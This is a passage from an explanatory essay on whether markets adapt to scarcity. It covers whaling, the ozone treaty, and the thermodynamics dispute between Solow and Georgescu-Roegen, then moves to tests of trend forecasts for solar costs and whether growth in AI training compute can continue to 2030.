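This is Simon's whole sequence, including the lower price at the end, but price was not the only cause. Sperm oil's price fell by more than a quarter between 1855 and 1858, before anyone drilled for petroleum, even though whalers were landing barely more of it. Buyers were probably moving to other fuels such as camphine, made from turpentine, and the financial panic of 1857 may also have reduced demand. University of Michigan's *Whale oil* argues that kerosene alone could not have caused such a fast change, and partly credits war and federal pricing decisions. *Whale blubber and horse manure*, by the economist Gernot Wagner, describes how Union shipowners kept their whalers in port during the Civil War for fear of Confederate raiders.

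Nobody could have counted on petroleum in advance, either. In 1865, six years after drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania, the economist W. Stanley Jevons considered it and concluded that it would never relieve the coal shortage he expected in England.

The market could replace whale oil in lamps without preserving the whales. Fielding's *What have whales got to do with fossil fuels and renewable energy* describes the sociologist Richard York's argument that petroleum did not save whales, because engines later let whalers chase blue and fin whales that had been too fast for sailing ships. Breakthrough Journal's *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* replies that kerosene, coal gas and electric light did spare whales in the nineteenth century, though it accepts that petroleum led to industrial whaling. The two accounts are compatible, since substitutes reduced one reason for killing whales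 and petroleum then made killing them easier.

### When price makes things worse, or doesn't exist

Nobody owned the whales, so whalers lacked Hotelling's reason to wait, which is that a mine owner who leaves ore in the ground still has it next year. If a captain spared a whale, the next ship could take it. High prices therefore led to more hunting. In Kaiser's data, the American fleet took about 3 barrels of oil per ton of shipping in an average year of the 1830s and about half that in the 1850s.

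Fisheries open to all have the same problem. When fish get scarce, the price at the dock rises, it pays to send out more boats, and the stock shrinks faster. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, after centuries of fishing, because the cod had nearly disappeared. Yet people eat more fish than ever. According to Econlib's *The market finds a way* (2019), the ocean catch peaked in the mid-1990s and fish farms have supplied all the growth since. Adaptation has worked for diners, which fits the theory well because fish farmers own their fish. But farming doesn't rebuild wild stocks, which usually takes a quota or a ban.

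Ehrlich's later point about public goods applies most clearly to greenhouse gases, since power stations in most of the world can release carbon dioxide for free. Wagner argues in *We're running out of atmosphere* that we will run out of room in the atmosphere for carbon dioxide long before we run out of fossil fuels. If he is right, the oil discoveries that contradicted peak-oil forecasts worsen the problem by keeping fuel cheap. Inventors have produced substitutes such as solar panels, but for decades few buyers had reason to pay extra for them without a subsidy or a tax on pollution.

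The ozone layer is the most encouraging of these cases. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve the use of the main gases and later to phase them out. The layer is now slowly recovering. Simon listed it among scares that he thought recycled the same rhetoric, and he was wrong about that one. Invention was a large part of the solution here too, since chemical firms developed the replacement gases. But they did so because a treaty was about to take away the market for the old gases, not because a shortage had made those gases expensive.

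### The objection from physics

Ecological economists think Simon's optimism fails even where markets work well. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who founded the field, argued in 1971 that production turns useful energy and concentrated materials into waste heat and scattered rubbish, and that the laws of thermodynamics make this irreversible. Burning coal destroys no energy, for example, but most of the energy ends up as lukewarm heat that can do little work. He concluded that technical progress has a limit, because every product needs some minimum of energy and matter.

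Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, reconstructs his dispute with Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, who had put natural resources into the standard model of economic growth. Solow assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1, as in the middle row of the factory table. Output then requires some of the resource, but the amount needed per unit can shrink towards zero as capital accumulates. He showed that a constant population could keep up constant consumption forever from a finite stock, provided that capital contributes more to output than the resource does. (In the formula Q = K^α R^β L^γ, where L is labour, this means that α is greater than β.)

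Solow wrote in 1974 that the world can "get along without natural resources" if other inputs can very easily replace them. Critics often quote this remark, and *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?* (Fix, 2020) opens with it, including the condition. Solow's model shows what follows if the condition holds, but gives no evidence that it does. He assumed it partly because the alternative made the problem trivial. If a barrel of oil can never yield more than a certain amount of output, a finite number of barrels yields a finite total output, and consumption must eventually fall.

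Herman Daly, a student of Georgescu-Roegen, revived the attack in 1997. He wrote that in the Solow–Stiglitz model, a cook could make a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. According to Washington State University's summary of a 1995 article of his, Daly regarded natural resources and man-made capital mainly as complements, which in the factory example means an elasticity below 1.

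Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, answered that the models were meant for the next 50 or 60 years and that nobody took their infinite horizon seriously. Over such a period, capital does replace resources. A soda can contains far less aluminium than it once did, and a calculator weighing a few ounces does the work of older machines that weighed pounds. He added that economists should measure output by the value of its services, which can rise without the output getting heavier. Solow thought the entropy law had no immediate practical importance over so short a time in so small a part of the universe. Daly replied that it does have practical importance, because it prevents anyone from burning the same lump of coal twice.

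Simon answered that the second law of thermodynamics applies to a bounded space. In *Resources and Population*, he says the relevant space includes the sun, which will last longer than people need to plan for. This answer works for energy but is less complete for materials, since sunlight doesn't supply copper, although cheap energy makes it easier to recycle copper or mine poorer ore.

Couix finds that neither side proved its case. Georgescu-Roegen based his limit on the maximum efficiency of heat engines and applied it to oil extraction, where it doesn't fit because a pump does not turn its own energy into oil. Solow and Stiglitz cited estimates of an elasticity of substitution above 1, but Stiglitz conceded that pessimists could expect it to fall as resources became scarcer. Data from periods when resources were plentiful can't show whether it will, just as early data can't show where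 an S-curve will level off. For the next few decades, thermodynamic limits probably matter less than whether other inputs can replace the scarce ones. In Daly's kitchen example, a bigger oven can't replace flour, so a forecaster has to find out which inputs are similarly hard to replace.

### Five conditions for adaptation

Simon's sequence can break at several points. It works when these conditions hold:

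1. The scarce thing has a price. Without one, users have no reason to economise and inventors have nothing to gain from a replacement. A price that a government holds down works badly for the same reason.

2. Substitutes exist, or inventors can find them. The elasticity of substitution has to be high enough for thrift, new supply and replacements to make up for what is missing. Even Simon made an exception for energy, which he thought nothing could replace, and he relied on nuclear fission to supply it at a constant or falling cost.

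3. The response is faster than the depletion. Simon thought industry had plenty of time because population grows slowly. If demand grows by 2% a year, a new source of supply that takes five years to build arrives when demand is 10% higher. If demand doubles every year, it is 32 times higher. Some responses take much longer than five years. England's Parliament was already restricting the use of wood for ironmaking in the 1580s, but Abraham Darby did not smelt iron successfully with coke, a fuel made from coal, until 1709.

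4. Those who respond gain by responding. Simon's best example is the tin and copper miners of Cornwall, who bid for sections of a mine and earned a share of the value of the ore they raised there. They became such good practical geologists that mines on four continents wanted them. The whaling captain had the opposite incentive, since other ships would have taken any whale he spared.

5. People can survive their errors and correct them. An inventor who fails loses some money, and someone else tries another approach. Simon argued that a mineral shortage is safe in this sense because it raises a price without endangering life, and he treated risk as a more serious question for pollution. No price can bring back an extinct species, and much of the carbon dioxide that people release today will stay in the air for centuries, whatever they learn in the meantime.

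## How far ahead can a trend be trusted?

When people keep finding ways around high costs, forecasters can extend the resulting trend. Solar panel makers, for example, have cut prices by about 10% a year since 1980. Researchers have tested how accurate forecasts based on such trends would have been, and the best evidence comes from the costs of manufactured goods.

### Testing forecasts on the past

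In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power, leaving 53.

Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, because each year's change starts from wherever the last one left the cost. To make a forecast, one starts from the latest cost and applies the average past change for every year ahead.

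Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means picking a date in the past, forecasting from the data available then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. They started from every possible year, used only the latest six years of costs (five yearly changes) each time, and looked up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. According to the model, the errors should follow this formula:

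average of (E/K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here E is the error in the logarithm of cost, m is the number of yearly changes in the record, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot reduce. The τ²/m term comes from misestimating the drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so misestimating the drift contributes more error than future shocks when a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back.

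Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The record contained 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt. The formula gives 32/30 × (17 + 289/33) = 27.5. Its square root is 5.2, and multiplying by K gives a typical error of 0.79 in the logarithm of the price. That is a factor of about 2.2, so a price anywhere between 7 and 33 cents per watt would be unsurprising.

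The same calculation for other horizons, and for a much shorter record with the same K, gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | factor of 3.2 | factor of 1.7 |
| 17 | factor of 6.3 | factor of 2.2 |

In the hindcasts, errors grew with the horizon and shrank with longer records, much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because one unusually bad year tends to follow another. When Farmer and Lafond allow for this, the typical error for 2030 rises to a factor of about 2.8, and there is a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. Beyond 11 years, costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

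These results are good for such a crude method, but the selection of technologies makes it look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies that had improved over the whole record, including the years they used to test the forecasts. A forecaster in the 1970s could not have known to leave out nuclear power, whose costs went up. The sample is also narrow, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware.

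Faster trends were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, but so erratically that the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 11 after five years. Nobody can yet run a comparable test on forecasts of artificial general intelligence because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

Most things don't get steadily cheaper. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) say that better mining methods have only roughly made up for poorer deposits. Farmer and Lafond mention a study of more than a hundred minerals in which no price changed as much as tenfold over a century. This counts against Ehrlich's forecasts of scarcity, but it also gives little support to Simon's forecast of ever cheaper materials, unless one measures prices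 in hours of work, as he preferred.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for any cost that falls by a constant percentage a year. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft factories, proposed a different rule in 1936. In Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles. In symbols:

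Moore: cost = a × e^(−bt)

Wright: cost = c × x^(−w)

where t is time, x is cumulative production, and the other letters are constants. The practical difference is large. If Moore's law is right, one can wait for a technology to get cheap. If Wright's law is right, somebody has to buy it while it is still expensive.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other rules by hindcasting on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues excluded it from the final comparison. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, the cost of launching a kilogram into space follows Wright's law very closely, but this too is a fit to past data, which is easier to achieve than a good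 forecast.

The two laws perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially. If cumulative production grows by 40% a year, it doubles about every two years, so a 20% cost reduction per doubling equals about 10% per year. Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades before Nagy and colleagues confirmed it in their data. Agreement between the two laws is therefore poor evidence that either is right. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

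Solar power may soon show whether costs fall with cumulative production, as Wright's law holds, or with time, as Moore's law holds. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026) reports that the world's solar capacity tripled in four years to pass 3,000 gigawatts (GW), doubling about every two and a half years. But the International Energy Agency expects only 547 GW of additions in 2026, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). At that pace, the next doubling would take about five and a half years. Wright's law predicts that costs would then fall less than half as fast as before, while Moore's law predicts no slowdown.

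### Expecting the levelling-off too early

Official forecasters of solar power did much worse than either law. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections, from nine teams of energy modellers, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, that made systems 80% cheaper, compared with 23% under the average projection.

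The modellers knew about Wright's law, and many used it. But they also set floors below which costs could not fall, and limits on how fast anyone could build. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the floors, and real costs repeatedly fell below them. A 2010 forecast that simply applied Wright's law was far more accurate.

Way and colleagues' own hindcasts also look impressive, with most later costs of solar, wind and batteries falling inside the predicted range. But the hindcasts used the amount of capacity that was later built, which someone forecasting in real time would also have had to predict.

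Growth in renewable capacity has proved difficult to predict. In 2015 the IEA's main scenario projected that the world would add a steady 144 GW a year until 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015). The world added 800 GW in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). In 2018 the agency's baseline projected that yearly solar additions would decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reports that the agency habitually raised the starting point each year to match the latest data and then drew a flat line from there.

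The IEA can fairly defend its long-range outlooks as scenarios showing what would follow from the policies governments had announced, but it also publishes five-year forecasts. Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, found that those had consistently been too low as well, and that the newest one still showed growth slowing. However, a study of all the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found its projections of total energy demand largely accurate. Total demand changes slowly, which makes it easier for a cautious forecaster to predict.

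Extending the exponential would also have failed, but in the opposite direction, by overestimating solar energy. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, and that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. The same curve gives about 11% for 2025, but solar panels supplied around 9% of the world's electricity that year, which is perhaps 4% of the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does.

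Astral Codex Ten claims that solar deployment grew at the same rate every year while forecasters kept expecting it to stop. That was roughly true for a long time, but yearly additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to RenewEconomy. The IEA expects 547 GW in 2026, which would be 14% below its figure for 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade. China, which built over half of the new capacity in 2025, has changed its rules so that solar producers must sell on the open market at much lower prices. For 2030 the IEA forecasts 632 GW, almost exactly the 2025 level, so it is again forecasting a flat trend. The trade association SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW for that year.

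Solar costs fell smoothly through most of this period, while the amount of solar built depended on Chinese electricity rules. AI training compute is also something people build and pay for, so solar deployment is a closer precedent for it than solar prices are.

Similarly, each United Nations fertility projection that Astral Codex Ten plots starts to level off at about the date when demographers made it. The post acknowledges that South Korea's fertility may have levelled off in 2025, though Colombia's and Chile's were still falling. It plots only countries with declining birth rates, so it can't show how often the demographers were right elsewhere.

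### Missing the levelling-off

Air speed is an example of the opposite mistake. The official record rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,332 km/h in 1965, or about 6% a year. At that rate, aircraft would have passed 40,000 km/h, fast enough to leave the Earth, by about 2006, but the record has stood at 3,530 km/h since 1976. It stalled because nobody wanted to buy a faster jet, not because of a physical limit. The X-15, a rocket plane dropped from a bomber, flew twice as fast in 1967.

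Growth in processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, stopped more abruptly. Intel's fastest chip ran at 66 megahertz in 1993 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a rise of about 45% a year. Twenty more years at that rate would have brought it to about 6,000 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest chip in 2024 ran at 6.2 gigahertz. The trend had depended on engineers lowering the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, which kept the heat under control. When they could no longer lower it much, running chips faster made them hotter.

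Chip makers then put several processors on each chip, so computers kept improving even though clock speed stalled. The number of transistors per chip kept rising, although that trend has slowed. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes how the doubling time lengthened from one year to eighteen months and then to two years. A forecaster in 2004 who extrapolated transistor counts would have done well, but one who extrapolated clock speeds would have been wrong by a factor of a thousand, even though both had decades of clean data from the same industry.

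### Why fitting an S-curve doesn't help

Fitting an S-curve to data gives a poor estimate of where growth will level off if the data end before the inflection point. When a quantity has reached 6% of its ceiling, its growth is only 6% slower than it would be without a ceiling, and errors in the data may be as large as that difference.

Take the earlier example of a quantity that starts at 1, at first doubles every year, and has a true ceiling of 1,000. It reaches 7.9 in year 3 and 60.2 in year 6. An S-curve has three unknowns, so measurements at years 0, 3 and 6 are just enough to solve for the ceiling. If z stands for 1/y at each of these dates, the solution is

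L = (z₀ + z₃ − 2z₂)/(z₀z₃ − z₂²)

with z₀, z₂ and z₃ here marking the earliest, middle and latest measurement. Suppose the first two are perfect and the latest is slightly off. The table compares the result with a second fit in year 12, well past the inflection point, from measurements at years 0, 6 and 12:

| Error in the latest measurement | Ceiling fitted in year 6 | Ceiling fitted in year 12 |
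|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 467 | 937 |
| 3% too low | 599 | 962 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3% too high | 2,719 | 1,039 |
| 5% too high | No ceiling | 1,065 |

In year 6, a 5% error in one direction halves the estimated ceiling, and a 5% error in the other direction produces an estimate with no ceiling. By year 12, the same error has little effect on the estimate, but the quantity has already reached 80% of its ceiling and most of the growth to be forecast has already happened.

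Errors of 5% are normal even for something as easy to count as solar panels. The IEA's first count of capacity added in 2025 was 605 GW (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026). Its later figure was 634 GW, and SolarPower Europe's was 664 GW. More measurements would average out some of the noise, but only if the quantity follows this particular S-curve, an assumption that can't be checked with early data. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons relies on the same assumption.

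### Expecting a trend to last as long again

If the data can't show when a trend will end, one might still want a rough probability. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, derived one from Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993.

It follows from one assumption, that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. Call the fraction of its life that has already passed F. Then F is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend is T years old, its whole life is T/F. It lasts at least t more years if T/F is at least T + t, which means that F is at most T/(T + t). The chance of that is simply

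T/(T + t)

With T at seven years and t at two, the trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years, which leaves Alexander's 22% chance that it ends within that time. "As long again" is the median, so a seven-year trend has an even chance of lasting another seven. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance that a trend lasts enormously long, so Alexander's "on average" is slightly inaccurate.

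The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends on the starting date, and Alexander calls his own somewhat arbitrary. Someone who thinks the present trend in AI began two years ago gets a 50% chance that it ends within the next two years, and the formula cannot determine which starting date is right.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people notice trends that have already lasted. Suppose nobody pays attention to a trend until it is five years old. A seven-year-old trend has then been visible for only two years. Applying the same derivation to those two years gives a 50% chance that the trend will end within the next two years, instead of 22%. The bias is worse if people pay the most attention when growth is fastest, as in a stock-market bubble.

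Knowledge of the causes should override the rule, as Alexander agrees. Solar power shows how much difference this can make. SolarPower Europe expects the solar market to shrink in 2026 for the first time in over 20 years. Applying the rule at the start of the year would have given this a chance of at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. Anyone who knew that China had changed its electricity rules, and how much of the world's solar capacity it builds, should have put the chance far higher. Patel (2026), in *Chart*, reports that analysts had expected the slower pace. But in August the research firm BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW for 2026, and by the end of November it had cut that to 556 GW.

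But the energy modellers also thought they understood the causes, and their forecasts were less accurate than a straight line on a logarithmic chart. They had mostly built floors and limits into their models because of a general feeling that such fast progress could not last. By contrast, the change in China's rules was a specific, dated event that directly reduced what builders could earn, and chip engineers could measure the heat from their processors. A forecaster who can identify a specific cause like these has good reason to depart from the trend. Otherwise, they should probably extend it, with error margins as wide as the hindcasts suggest.

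## Can the growth of AI computing power continue?

AI training compute has grown very fast and has a short record, two traits that made forecasts less accurate in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. The first forecasts of how long the growth would last date from 2018, long enough ago to score them.

### Four forecasts and their outcomes

OpenAI started the debate with *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), usually known as "AI and Compute", which covers the largest training runs from 2012 to 2017. In 2012 AlexNet, an image classifier, trained for under a week on two graphics cards. Five years later AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much computation. The computation used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI thought this growth could continue for several more years, because the largest runs still used hardware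 worth only a few million dollars. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, told a US congressional committee that he expected it to continue for another five years.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) estimated how long the largest AI training runs could keep growing before they became too expensive. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. Computation was getting cheaper much more slowly than the runs were growing, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey supposed that a technology company might spend $20 billion on one run, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research in a year. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the same share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. Costs would reach the company limit in about four years and the government limit in five or six. Specialised chips that made computation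 a thousand times cheaper would add three or four more years, so Carey estimated that the trend could last between 3.5 and 10 years.

The trend ended almost at once. According to *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post from early 2021, the largest training run had grown by less than one doubling since 2018, compared with about ten doublings in the three years before. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost perhaps $5–12 million to train. Carey's upper limit was correct, but the trend ended when runs still cost less than a thousandth of what he thought a company could afford.

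Some of the early growth was probably a one-off. According to OpenAI's own history, few researchers before 2014 had the software to train on many chips at once. Once they had it, going from two chips to hundreds was cheap. After that, each tenfold increase in computing power meant paying for roughly ten times as many chips.

*AI and Compute* (2022), by Lohn and Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the old trend to show that it could not continue. At constant prices, training one model would cost more than the yearly output of the United States by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, that would be delayed only until May 2027. By the end of 2025, a single training run would occupy every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser suspected that growth had already slowed, and expected future progress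 to come far more from efficiency than from huge increases in compute.

Their arithmetic was right for tenfold growth, but growth continued at a slower rate. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, or about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Tenfold growth from AlphaGo Zero would have produced a run almost 20,000 times larger than Grok 4's.

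In the same year as Lohn and Musser, Epoch AI projected training compute from a longer record and a slower trend. It estimated that compute had doubled every six months since 2010, and assumed that growth would eventually slow to a doubling about every 20 months, as in earlier decades. It gave a 75% weight to this slowdown happening after about 8 years, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18 years. For 2025 it projected a largest training run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26, but Grok 4 used more than three times that upper bound.

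| Forecast | Trend | Expected end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | Tenfold a year | Not for several years | Ended about when OpenAI published it |
| Carey (2018) | Tenfold a year | 2022–2028, because of cost | Ended earlier, with cost far below the limits |
| CSET (2022) | Tenfold a year | Soon, because of cost and chip supply | Had already ended, but slower growth continued |
| Epoch AI (2022) | Fourfold a year | Most likely around 2030 | Still growing in 2025, and above the projected range |

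Carey's limits have also moved. Brockman has since testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That covers all of the company's computing, not just a single training run, but it is two and a half times what Carey thought a technology company could spend. Like mineral reserves, research budgets reflect what is worthwhile at the moment, and firms raise them when they expect better returns.

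### The limits to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Growth at that rate leads to a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. This is 10,000 times as large as the run that produced GPT-4, and GPT-4's run was larger than GPT-2's by about the same factor. The study ignores past budgets and estimates how much of each necessary input one developer could obtain:

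| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the calculation | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

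Epoch AI based its estimate of chip supply on manufacturers' plans to expand the two most constrained steps in production: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. After allowing for competition between developers and for the chips they need to serve users, it estimated that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be left for one training run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision, so 100 million of them working at a third of that speed would finish the run in about five months.

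The delays in the last row would limit training even if chips were free. A model learns in steps, and each step must finish before the next begins. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the model learns little from the extra text. Larger models therefore need more steps, and the small delays in each step add up until the run takes too long to be worth doing. Epoch AI assumed runs would last between two and nine months.

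It concluded that 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely feasible, and that developers would run short of electricity first and chips second. That is a little overconfident, because the ranges for electricity, chips and data all begin below 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and a developer needs enough of all three at once. Training compute is on schedule so far, though, since fourfold yearly growth from Grok 4 would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029.

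The study didn't try to determine whether anyone would pay for the run. At its ratio of chips to computation, the run would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's chip sales data, an Nvidia B200 costs $37,000 and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the chips would cost around $320 billion. If chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, that would fall to around $110 billion by 2029, excluding buildings and power. Several companies could raise that much, but few would risk it without expecting a very valuable model.

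### How the starting date changes the trend

Nearly all public estimates of AI computing capacity come from Epoch AI, which infers them from chip makers' revenue, so its estimates are not independent checks on each other, even when they differ. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, it reported growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

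This looks like a slowdown during 2026, but most of it comes from the choice of starting date. Adding up the Nvidia chips in the January data gives these totals for the third quarter of each year:

| Third quarter | Nvidia chips sold (H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6-fold |
| 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4-fold |
| 2025 | 2,373,000 | 2.9-fold |

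From 2022 to 2025, sales grew 3.2-fold a year. Excluding the first year, which included the launch of the H100 and the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT, lowers the rate to 2.6-fold, although growth was faster in the last year than in the one before. Epoch AI estimates industry-wide growth at roughly sixfold in calendar year 2023.

The January estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which excludes the October figure. The interval measures noise around a single steady trend, so it doesn't account for the possibility that growth surged and then slowed.

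Over five years, quarterly sales would multiply by 98 if they grew 2.5-fold a year, by 391 at 3.3-fold and by almost 8,000 at sixfold. The October figure is the better default, because a surge that followed one product launch is a poor guide to ordinary years. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which was not yet included in the company's sales figures for the quarter ending in July.

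Estimates of growth in training compute also depend on the starting date. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute grew only about 2.8-fold a year between AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large run for 2017, and Grok 4.

### When the largest developers run out of room

A developer can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, together used 15–20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both rates continue, the share grows by a third each year. The table starts at 20% and adds a second case in which the world's capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, as the October figure suggests:

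| Years after 2025 | Share if world capacity triples yearly | Share if it grows 2.5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | – |
| 5 | 84% | – |

After that, the two companies can grow only about as fast as chip makers add capacity. Starting at 15% would delay the first case by a year. Later figures suggest that the second case is at least as plausible. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and threefold at OpenAI. If each dollar also buys 30% more computation every year, Anthropic's capacity is growing about fivefold a year and OpenAI's about fourfold.

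But the other 80% of the world's AI compute is already in use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. They use those chips to train their own models, choose which posts and advertisements people see, and, in Google's case, serve cloud customers. To get 80% of the total, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to outbid the current users. This has begun to happen. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its competitor xAI had built for itself. If Google and Meta expand their own AI laboratories instead, OpenAI and Anthropic will sooner run out of existing compute they can buy or rent.

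Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to stop abruptly when growth in computing power slows. Even if chip sales stopped growing, the total stock of chips would still increase. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of which were added that year. Adding 13 million every year would raise the total by two thirds in the first year and by 40% in the second.

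The computing power used for a single training run also has far more room to grow than a company's total. Running at a third of their top speed, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could have done all the computation for Grok 4 in less than a day. A developer short of chips could use a larger share of them for training, leaving fewer for experiments and customers. Even if growth in training compute fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year in the middle of 2028, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the middle of 2030, about eight months later than on the original trend, though the slowdown would matter more in the 2030s.

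### Building times

When buyers want more chips than exist, new factories and data centres have to be built, which takes time. The last step, putting delivered chips into service, is the quickest. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and later that year it had cut this to weeks.

Data centre build times vary a great deal. Epoch AI's June 2026 list of large sites shows no working chips at xAI's Colossus 2 in February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents by October. The list tracks Meta's Hyperion from at least December 2024, but that site's first chips are due only after the end of 2026. New chip and memory factories usually take several years to plan, build and equip.

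The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The June list can be used to test whether this will continue, because the largest sites for 2027 were already in planning. Colossus 2 was due to pass a million H100-equivalents in July 2026. The next record on the list is a Google site, which should reach 2 million in October 2027. Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million in January 2028, short of the roughly 5 million that the trend would give. Builders may still announce a larger site and finish it by then, since Colossus 2 took only months, but they may also finish the planned sites late.

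Delays like these are a bigger problem in AI than they were in mining, because demand grows much faster. If demand for computation grows 2.5-fold a year and a factory takes three years to build, demand will be nearly 16 times higher when it opens than when work began. Its owners have to choose its size long before they know whether demand will grow that much, and building one too large could ruin them.

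### Memory and money

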